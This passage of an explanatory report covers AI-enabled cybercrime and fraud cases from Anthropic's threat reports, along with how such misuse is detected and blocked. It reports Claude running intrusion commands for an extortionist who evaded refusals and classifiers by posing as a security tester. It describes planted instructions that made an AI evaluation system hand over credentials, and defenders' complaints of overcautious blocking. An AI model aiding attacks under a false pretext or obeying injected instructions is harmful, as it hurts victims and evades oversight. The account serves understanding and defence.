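In the remaining cases, Claude either supplied a skill that someone lacked or helped someone who already had the skill get more done. For example, a person who can't program can have Claude write a program, and an experienced programmer can use it to finish a week's work in a day. The first kind of help lets more people commit a given crime, while the second lets people who could already commit it do so more often.

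GTG-2002 seems to fit the second description better, because the hacker supplied the attack methods. This doesn't prove the hacker was skilled, since people can copy methods they don't fully understand.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. The government takes an estimated 85 to 90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), and uses some of the money to pay for nuclear weapons. An accomplice in the United States often receives the employer's laptop and keeps it online at home, so that the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be in America. A home with several such laptops is called a laptop farm.

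The scheme is older than large language models, but Anthropic found that workers now used Claude at every stage. They had Claude invent careers and project histories, adapt résumés to job advertisements and prepare answers for interviews. Some also used it during live coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, respond to colleagues' comments on that code and draft everyday messages.

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
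|---|---|
| Front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Back-end development (the parts that run on a server) | 3% |

Anthropic says about 80% of the usage was consistent with people doing a job rather than looking for one. Programming of all kinds makes up 90% of the usage, and the programming that wasn't for a job may have gone into coding tests and portfolios. The percentages cover only the work that workers asked Claude to do.

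Anthropic concluded that the workers depended completely on Claude and did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without it. Its simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook, what a smiley means and what a colleague meant by the first picnic of the season. North Korea used to train such workers for years at institutions like Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic says AI has eliminated that limit.

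Other evidence suggests that many of the workers can program. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said they were not fluent in English, probably held three or four jobs at once and needed AI to keep up with the work and the messages. Those difficulties concern language and workload rather than programming. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), eleven governments called the workers "skilled".

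The sample may explain part of the difference. Anthropic identified the accounts through public reporting and private intelligence sharing, and it could see only workers who used Claude. Competent programmers who rarely ask for help leave far fewer traces than struggling ones. Competent programmers also ask basic questions about tools they haven't used before. The evidence that AI makes up for poor English is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has replaced training in programming, although it may have done that for some workers.

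The workers also use AI for the impersonation itself. CrowdStrike's investigators saw them looking for face-swapping applications and paying premium prices for deepfake services, according to Fortune (2025). On the day Anthropic published its report, the United States, Japan and South Korea said that many workers relied on AI tools and foreign helpers to hide their identities (Insurance Journal, 2025).

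The scheme continued through 2026. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a cell that used AI in job interviews. *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (SC Media, 2026) reported that another security company, DTEX, traced $1.97 million in payments between December 2025 and February 2026 through a North Korean defence company under sanctions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million a year for the whole scheme.

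By September 2026, North Korean workers were also applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical*. Sales and marketing usually require good English, so AI may have made these jobs easier to get. The workers could also have paid other people to help them.

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Federal agents had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the two arrested Americans allegedly helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Prosecutors say that operation ran from 2019 until around July 2025 (IANS, *US busts North Korean IT network, 14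 charged*, 2026). It began about three years before ChatGPT's release, so the workers could get jobs without modern chatbots.

The FBI's October warning also suggests that AI has not removed every limit on the scheme, since the workers seem to have still found it worthwhile to pay people to do programming work. Thousands of workers were still active, and they increasingly hired freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, to do their assignments for a fraction of the salary. Some freelancers also did job interviews for them. The FBI says the workers pay these helpers to avoid detection and to hold more jobs at once.

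### The ransomware seller GTG-5004

A criminal based in the United Kingdom, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, used Claude to develop and sell ransomware. This business model, in which one person supplies the software and others use it to attack victims, is known as ransomware-as-a-service. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025.

The seller offered three products. The program that encrypts a victim's files cost $400, a full kit that included a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool that disguised other programs so that security software would not recognise them cost $1,200. The seller advertised the products to criminals but described them as "for educational and research use only".

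Of the ten cases, this is the clearest example of AI supplying a skill the seller lacked. Anthropic says the seller had only basic coding skills and did not appear able to write or fix the most important parts of the software, such as the encryption, without Claude. Early versions had basic encryption and ways to avoid detection. Later ones made it harder for victims to recover their files and gave attackers more control over infected machines. At each stage the seller told Claude what to add, and Claude supplied the technical knowledge.

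Criminals could buy ransomware kits before AI, but only someone who knew how to write ransomware could make them. With Claude, a person without that knowledge could make and sell them too. Buyers need even less knowledge than the seller, because the kits arrive finished.

There is little evidence that many others have done the same. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that AI mostly helped criminals who could already program, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. GTG-5004 may therefore be unusual, though similar cases may not show up in the posts because sellers have good reason not to tell customers that an AI model wrote the product.

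Anthropic banned the account and alerted its partners. It published the software's prices but no sales figures, and it didn't identify any victims. A ban stops a seller from using Claude for further development, at least through that account, but it doesn't disable copies already sold.

Another case in the report looks similar but involves a more capable person. A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malicious software that stole data and took screenshots, and disguised it as ordinary applications such as Zoom. Anthropic titled the case "No-code malware", although the developer knew the inner workings of Windows well and used Claude mainly to save the work of writing the code.

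Within two hours of Claude generating the code, samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the developer might already be using the software against victims. Malware developers also upload their own files to see whether security products detect them, so the uploads alone don't prove that the software was in use.

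### The campaign against Vietnam

A Chinese hacker or group used Claude for nine months in attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure. Anthropic linked the attacker to China based on their language, methods and choice of targets, which matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia. It thinks the campaign was probably an intelligence operation. Unlike GTG-2002, this attacker probably wanted information for a government rather than a ransom.

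Anthropic's two accounts differ on how far the attacks got. Anthropic says in the full report that the attacker "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. In the announcement published the same day, it mentions only an attempt to compromise telecommunications infrastructure.

The attacker used Claude to write tools that scanned Vietnamese networks for weaknesses, improve methods of obtaining passwords and analyse the scan results. Claude also helped plan how to move from one computer to others. Anthropic describes Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in this case, whereas in the extortion case Claude itself ran commands inside victims' networks.

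The attacker had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, and could presumably have written many of the tools without Claude. Claude saved time on each tool, which let the attacker get more done over a nine-month campaign against several kinds of target.

Anthropic says the attacker used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how cyberattacks work. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in an intrusion, such as getting into a network, staying there undetected or copying data out. Each tactic contains many techniques, which are specific ways to achieve it. An attacker who used AI for one technique in each of 12 tactics would get the same count as one who used it for every technique in them.

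The figure therefore shows that Claude was useful in most parts of the campaign, but not how much it contributed to each. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the range of techniques with a risk score for 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The score combines the threat an attacker poses, the help the model could give and the possible harm. The correlation was only 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. GTG-1002, the later espionage campaign, used 13 tactics and received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used a similar range. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built a system in which the agent carried out successive stages by itself.

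Anthropic shared intelligence about the Vietnam campaign with the relevant authorities. In its September 2026 report, it described another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, without connecting it to the earlier attacks. That group targeted about fifty organisations, including a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its AI agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away. Two of the operators had relevant training as students at a school of computer and communication engineering, but the agents let them run far more work at once than they could have supervised step by step.

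### The fraud services

The last four cases concern fraud. In one, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum connected Claude to records that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited, ranked the victim's interests and built a profile that could help criminals choose whom to attack. The user already had advanced data-processing skills, so Claude mainly saved them the work of reading the records, as it did when GTG-2002 had it sort stolen files.

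A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only shop for stolen credit cards. The shop checked whether cards still worked before reselling them, and could switch between three checking services if one failed. Anthropic says such a system would typically require a team of skilled developers. It also describes the operator as technically sophisticated, so this is another case of Claude helping a skilled person do the work of a team.

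The third case was a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped romance scammers, who pretend to be in love with their victims to get money from them. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence, and used other companies' models to improve profile pictures. With Claude, scammers could write fluent, sympathetic messages to people in the United States, Japan and Korea without speaking their languages well. The messages lacked the clumsy phrasing that had previously been a warning sign for victims.

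The fourth criminal launched a service selling synthetic identities, which typically combine real and invented personal details. Anthropic says the criminal used Claude for various parts of the service's infrastructure. The report lists the same tactics for this case as for the card shop, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear exactly what Claude did and whether it supplied skill, labour or both.

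Romance fraud has since become more automated. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a Chinese app studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to operate many of the profiles on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio claimed in the apps that every profile was human. It also hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do, and there was about one real profile for every three artificial ones.

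Anthropic calls this operation, GTG-15001, a "cousin" of the Telegram bot. The bot wrote messages for human scammers, who still had to manage their conversations with victims. The studio used its personas to automate the conversations, so its staff could reach thousands of people without writing to each one.

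## How Anthropic found the hacker, and what was stopped

Anthropic found the people in its August 2025 report in several ways. It mentions how it found GTG-2002, the extortion case, only in passing, in its account of the campaign against Vietnam. Anthropic says there that it identified that campaign's attacker through "ad hoc threat hunting", as it had in the extortion case. Threat hunting means searching records for signs of an attacker without waiting for an automated alert. "Ad hoc" suggests that this search wasn't routine.

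Anthropic hasn't said what prompted the search. Its November 2025 report on the espionage campaign GTG-1002 dates its "vibe hacking" findings to June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering a talk by Jacob Klein, gives a similar date for the discovery, about two months after a case from spring 2025. It also calls the extortionist a Russian cybercriminal. The August report doesn't call the hacker Russian, although its simulated examples include a request for replies in Russian.

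If Anthropic found the case in June, it announced it roughly two months later. The "last month" in which the hacker may have affected 17 organisations would then probably be the month before the discovery, not before the announcement.

### The defences the hacker got past

Anthropic already had several defences that might have caught the hacker earlier. Klein and an investigator on his team describe them in Anthropic's video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime* (2025). The company trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, which automatically flag likely misuse, and separate rules that check prompts for signs of malicious activity. Anthropic looks for suspicious signs when someone opens an account, and it exchanges information about known offenders with governments and other companies.

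The investigator says the hacker got past both the model's training and the defences behind it by posing as a security tester. After the case, Anthropic introduced a detection method so that its standard enforcement would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that this enforcement had missed the hacker.

### Automatic bans at sign-up

Anthropic's sign-up checks worked much better against the North Korean group in the same report. That group sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. On 22 October 2024 it created four Claude accounts. Automated checks immediately banned two, and the group abandoned the other two. It never sent a prompt from any of the four.

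The group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic doesn't say exactly what triggered the bans, but these addresses are the likely reason, since there were no prompts to examine. Such a check depends on someone having recognised the attacker before, so it would do little against a hacker who signed up with a new email address and an unfamiliar connection.

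The bans kept the group from using Claude, but the campaign continued. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the group went on to develop new malware and compromised more than 140 victims worldwide.

### Clio

Anthropic found the Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, its tool for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar. A model then gives each group a title and a description. Analysts can browse thousands of these groups without reading the conversations.

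Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, it reproduced the broad categories with 94% accuracy.

Grouping conversations can expose misuse that isn't visible in any one of them. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated the accounts, found they were working together and removed them.

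Anthropic describes Clio as privacy-preserving. In ordinary use, it discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes groups whose descriptions reveal private information. These measures don't guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to written descriptions, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information can be extracted from Clio's results.

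For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both of these protections so that a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts and review the conversations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Clio nevertheless led Anthropic to a single malware developer. Anthropic doesn't explain how. The developer kept returning to improve the code and used Claude through its website, Claude Code and direct connections from other software, which may have produced enough similar conversations to form a noticeable group.

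GTG-2002 probably left many similar conversations too. But Clio can't establish what a user intends, and Tamkin and colleagues say it may miss misuse when the user's stated purpose is false. It could group a hacker who claims to be testing a client's security with people who really are.

Clio also analyses conversations only after they happen. Samples of the developer's malware were on VirusTotal within two hours, so Anthropic would have had to run Clio and review the results almost immediately to act before the malware left the developer's computer.

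### Tips from outside

People outside Anthropic can see things that it can't, such as advertisements for criminal services and complaints from victims. A lead from an independent researcher helped Anthropic find the Telegram bot for romance scammers, and outside information also led it to the North Korean remote workers.

The remote workers would have been difficult to find from their conversations alone. The investigator says in the video that only about 10% of their activity looked suspicious, mainly fake résumés and answers to interview questions. Much of the rest looked like ordinary office work, and one person asked Claude how a muffin differs from a cupcake. Even the résumés were weak evidence, because honest job seekers ask for the same help. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice. Anthropic could also recognise the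 workers from information about the internet connections they used.

Tips continued to help Anthropic find misuse in 2026. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian influence operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya that disguised coordinated political messages as ordinary people's opinions.

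| How Anthropic found the misuse | What this depends on | Example | How far the misuse got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual hunting | Investigators looking in the right place | GTG-2002 | The hacker stole data and demanded ransoms |
| Automatic ban at sign-up | Signs that link a new account to a known attacker | North Korean group, October 2024 | The group created accounts but sent no prompts |
| Clio | Similar conversations that form a group | Russian-speaking malware developer | Samples of the malware appeared publicly within two hours |
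| Outside tip | Someone else noticing the misuse first | Romance-scam bot | The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users |

### Why rare misuse is hard to screen for

Klein says in the video that cases like these are very rare. This makes them hard to find automatically, because even an accurate screen will produce mostly false alerts if almost everyone it checks is innocent.

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to criminals, and its classifier flags 99% of the criminal accounts and only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 990 criminal accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would be right. These numbers are invented, and a real classifier might do much worse.

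If the company banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban about ten innocent people for every criminal. If employees spent 15 minutes checking each alert, they would need about 2,750 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. If the company made the classifier stricter about what counts as suspicious, and this cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% while still catching 99% of criminals, about half the alerts would be right. But a classifier that flags fewer innocent people usually misses more criminals.

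A second classifier would help most if it made different mistakes from the first, but false alarms tend to involve the same kinds of people. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of harmless programming questions, often about security or networking. People who test networks with the owner's permission ask about many of the same things as people who break into them, so a second classifier reading the same conversations may well flag the same users. Evidence from outside the conversations, such as an internet address linked to earlier crimes, is more useful for telling the two groups apart.

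The investigator says that Claude Code could break into a system, find the data and copy it out before a person had time to review an alert and understand what was happening. Klein adds that companies may need to rethink the usual arrangement, in which an automated system raises an alert and a person on duty decides what to do.

Manual hunting avoids some of these problems because investigators can follow a promising clue and combine different kinds of evidence. But they can examine only a small share of accounts, and they may have to read a lot before they understand a case. Finding GTG-2002 doesn't show how many similar hackers they missed.

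### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic describes four responses to the extortion campaign:

- It banned the accounts involved as soon as it discovered the operation.
- It worked on a classifier designed specifically for this kind of activity.
- It introduced another detection method, which it hasn't described.
- It shared technical indicators, the traces by which others can recognise an attacker.

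Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly on whether the classifier was finished. In the full report, Anthropic says it "began developing" the classifier, so the work may still have been going on. In the announcement published the same day, Anthropic says it has "developed" one. This leaves it unclear whether Anthropic could have blocked a second, similar hacker in late August 2025. Neither account includes any test of how well the classifier worked. Anthropic added further safeguards later.

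The accounts also name different recipients for the indicators. The report mentions "key partners", while the announcement mentions "relevant authorities". Anthropic may well have shared them with both. According to the video, the indicators Anthropic shares include internet and email addresses, which other companies can use to find the same person on their own platforms.

Anthropic doesn't say in either document whether it warned the victims. In its response to GTG-1002 a few months later, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It may also have notified the extortionist's victims without mentioning it. A warning could have let an organisation that hadn't yet noticed the intrusion change its passwords and look for whatever the hacker had left behind.

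### What "stopped" means

A company that says it has stopped a hacker may have prevented an attack, interrupted one already under way, or cut off the hacker's access after the damage was done. Only prevention spares the victim, though the other two can also be useful.

In *Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies*, an article on the technology site Tech.co, Cawley (2025) wrote that Anthropic had prevented the hack "before it came to fruition". Cawley wrote that the hacker "was attempting" to steal credentials and write ransom notes, and had potentially breached "up to 17 companies", although Anthropic had said at least 17 organisations.

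This is wrong about the campaign as a whole. The hacker had already stolen data from several organisations, and the announcement Cawley was summarising says that ransom notes appeared on victims' machines.

The ban may still have prevented some harm. If the hacker was partway through an attack when Anthropic closed the accounts, the ban interrupted it. It may also have spared organisations that the hacker would have attacked next. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 17 had lost data by then, how many had received a ransom demand or whether any of the attacks had failed.

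Anthropic usually says it "disrupted" an operation. In the weapons section of its September 2026 report, it explains that this means "we banned every account we could link to the actor", and says the bans shut down the whole operation in each case. But one of those cases involved a group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles, and Anthropic had evidence that the group had already built simulation software that could run without Claude. By this definition, Anthropic can disrupt an operation even if the people behind it keep what they have made and continue working.

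### What a ban cannot do

Banning the hacker did not recover the stolen files. The hacker presumably still had copies, along with the ransom notes Claude had written and the contact addresses in them. The hacker could still publish the files, sell them or keep demanding money from existing victims without further help from an AI model.

The ban also couldn't repair the victims' networks. The investigator says in the video that the hacker had left back doors, which are hidden ways to get back in. The victims would have had to find and remove these themselves and change any passwords the hacker had stolen.

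A later case shows more clearly that a ban has little effect on what someone has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system ran on local computers with a different AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban disrupted the software's development but not the system's deployment.

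A company can give investigators evidence, but it can't arrest anyone. The police still have to identify the person and find a country willing to act. Anthropic reported no arrest when it announced the case.

A ban also does not keep a determined person from coming back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, including virologists whose work worried the company. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic said it expected the people behind that operation to try again.

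Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. An API key is a secret code that lets software use an AI model on the key owner's account, so the attacker's activity appears to come from the owner. One hacker who targeted European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. If Anthropic blocks a stolen key, the attacker can switch to another, and the owner has to replace the blocked one.

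GTG-2002 could also have moved to another company's coding agent. The hacker's standing instructions were in an ordinary text file, which would probably need few changes to work with a different agent. The indicators Anthropic shared might help another company recognise the hacker, but email addresses and internet connections are easy to replace. The ban still took away the agent that had been doing much of the work, so the hacker would have needed a replacement to keep attacking new victims at the same pace.

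## Blocking hackers at the model, and where blocking fails

Anthropic banned GTG-2002 only after the hacker had stolen files. To stop such an attack earlier, a company has to recognise the harmful request before the model answers or the agent runs a command. After the case, Anthropic started work on a classifier for this kind of activity, and by late 2026 the company had several layers of safeguards that use different information.

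### What each layer sees

One layer of defence is Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. It can fail when a user lies about the purpose of the work, as GTG-2002 did, because Claude can judge a request only from the text in its context window.

Classifiers are separate from the model, and Anthropic distinguishes their blocks from the model's own refusals. They run during the conversation and can stop a request before Claude answers or cut off an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. This matters for coding agents because much of what an agent reads during an intrusion comes from files and command output. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic introduced the classifiers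 that scan each request for dangerous cybersecurity content before the model responds with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nearly eight months after it disclosed the extortion case.

Anthropic also checks the internal activity of Claude Fable, its most capable line of models open to the public. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its next words from them. A probe is a small program that recognises patterns in these numbers. According to Anthropic's technical documentation for Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work and passes anything it flags to a classifier, a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the software blocks the conversation. The probe probably needs little extra computation, since the model calculates the activations anyway, and the slower classifier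 runs only on the traffic the probe flags. Anthropic trained these classifiers mainly on long agentic tasks, which it considers the route to widespread abuse.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through other companies' services. It said it would use the data only for safety and not to train new models, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 With Guardrails for Cybersecurity and Biology* (2026). Anthropic hopes to catch threats including abuse spread over several requests and new kinds of attack, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Reviewers can compare an account's requests over weeks, but by then the model has answered the early ones.

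None of these layers identifies the user. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic does check the identity of people who want fewer restrictions on security work.

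### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and users have to apply to use it.

When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 as offensive hacking, the software normally sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model produced it. The conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Users can turn this rerouting off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the rerouting themselves.

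Rerouting keeps the stronger model's considerable extra hacking ability from the public. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131. Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on such tests because the classifiers consistently intervene.

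A hacker whose request is rerouted to Opus 4.8 may still get useful answers. CyberScoop describes the model's cybersecurity abilities as impressive, though not unique. Opus has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Rerouting disrupts an innocent user much less than a ban does, so the company can accept many more false alarms.

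Even with this margin, the safeguards have let some requests through. The American export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company says that probably no model can be made completely resistant. Internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards around its launch, and Anthropic said none had found a universal way around them.

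### Why no hacking case involved Fable or Mythos

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that the attackers in its cyber cases had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Another case in the report did involve these stronger models, but it concerned illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

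In the same passage, Anthropic mentions the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which may well have kept hackers away. But hackers also had little opportunity to use these models. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only a little over two of those nine months. It came out on 9 June, became unavailable three days later and returned on 1 July. Only a small number of approved partners could use Mythos 5. Some misuse from July and August may also have been discovered too late for the report.

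The statement covers only what Anthropic found, and the company chose its cases because they were notable or novel. A hacker who tried Fable and had every risky request rerouted might also appear in the records as an Opus user.

Anthropic's statement does show that attackers could do serious damage without the strongest models. Hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used the models Anthropic named to take more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Tighter controls on Fable would not have prevented that theft. The statement names families of models rather than versions, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks used models with real-time cybersecurity classifiers.

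### Testers and thieves ask for the same things

Penetration testers and thieves need many of the same abilities, such as finding weak systems and moving through a network, so security specialists call these abilities dual-use. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which often can't be verified from the request alone.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Benign requests include fixing known flaws and investigating a break-in. Low-risk dual-use work tends to help defenders, while high-risk dual-use work imitates an attack. Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders. Much of what GTG-2002 had Claude Code do in 2025 would count as high-risk dual-use or prohibited under the 2026 rules.

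| Task in the extortion campaign | Category for Fable 5 | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the internet for exposed systems | Low-risk dual use | Often allowed, but blocked in many cases as a precaution |
| Using stolen credentials and moving through a network | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Disguising malicious software | Prohibited | Blocked |
| Copying stolen data to the attacker's computers | Prohibited | Blocked |

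Other parts of the campaign are harder to classify. Sorting payroll files or working out how much cash an organisation has looks like accounting, unless something in the conversation shows that the files are stolen.

Anthropic sometimes uses the material a person is working on as a clue to who they are. Programmers write software as readable source code, and a tool then compiles it into a form that computers run. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which a program's owner normally has, but its classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic considers those searches more typical of attackers, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them.

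### Complaints from defenders

Security researchers soon complained that Fable 5 blocked ordinary work. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Both complaints appear in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

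A similar problem arose before Fable, when AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to help analyse malware that steals login details from Claude Code users. The request was blocked with a link to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's later list for Fable 5 counts taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, so by that standard the block was a mistake.

Some security companies argue that such restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode said in SecurityBrief US that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has verified access to Claude and a commercial interest in promoting it. His point is strongest for criminals who use stolen access or unmonitored models. A criminal with an ordinary Claude account faces the same classifiers as everyone else and would have to lie to pass the checks for verified access.

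At launch, Anthropic called Fable's safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce wrongful blocks. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. For Opus 5, Anthropic also considers signs that an account is trustworthy, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

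### Verified access

Defenders can also apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which have covered Mythos and newer Opus and Sonnet models since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware and checking reported flaws | Testing networks with permission and writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
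| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. A firm that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence such as an industry accreditation or, if it is small, at least two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

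A sentence in an instruction file would therefore not be enough to get GTG-2002 this kind of access. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Approved users may still be wrongly blocked.

The programme verifies the tester more thoroughly than the individual test. For example, an organisation's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't describe contacting that person. An approved user could still attack a network without permission, but Anthropic would usually know who the user was, and the programme normally requires it to retain the data.

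Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful.

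### Stolen keys

An attacker can use a stolen API key to hide behind its owner's identity and run attacks at the owner's expense, or can sell the key. Thieves often find keys that customers have accidentally left in public code, mobile apps or websites.

A classifier that checks the content of a request can work the same way no matter who sends it. Identity checks are much less useful against someone using stolen credentials, because they apply to the customer the credentials belong to. The account is also harder to review when the attacker's requests are mixed with those of a legitimate business.

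The ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Both attacks appeared to come from the company whose key they used.

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 targeted AI companies after attacking hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one of the earlier attacks, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then planted malicious instructions in material processed by an AI company's automated system for evaluating AI. The system handed over its credentials, including keys for several providers' models.

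The criminal then used the stolen keys to keep attacking that company and others. With keys for several providers, an attacker can spread the work so that no provider sees all of it. In a later campaign, GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had already worked and making small changes for each target. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those companies the criminal got into.

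GTG-50020 failed in more than a dozen different attempts to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the criminal never got into its systems; the stolen keys came from customers. The attempts suggest that at least some criminals think a stronger model is worth considerable effort, even though older models are already useful to them.

### Fraudulent resellers

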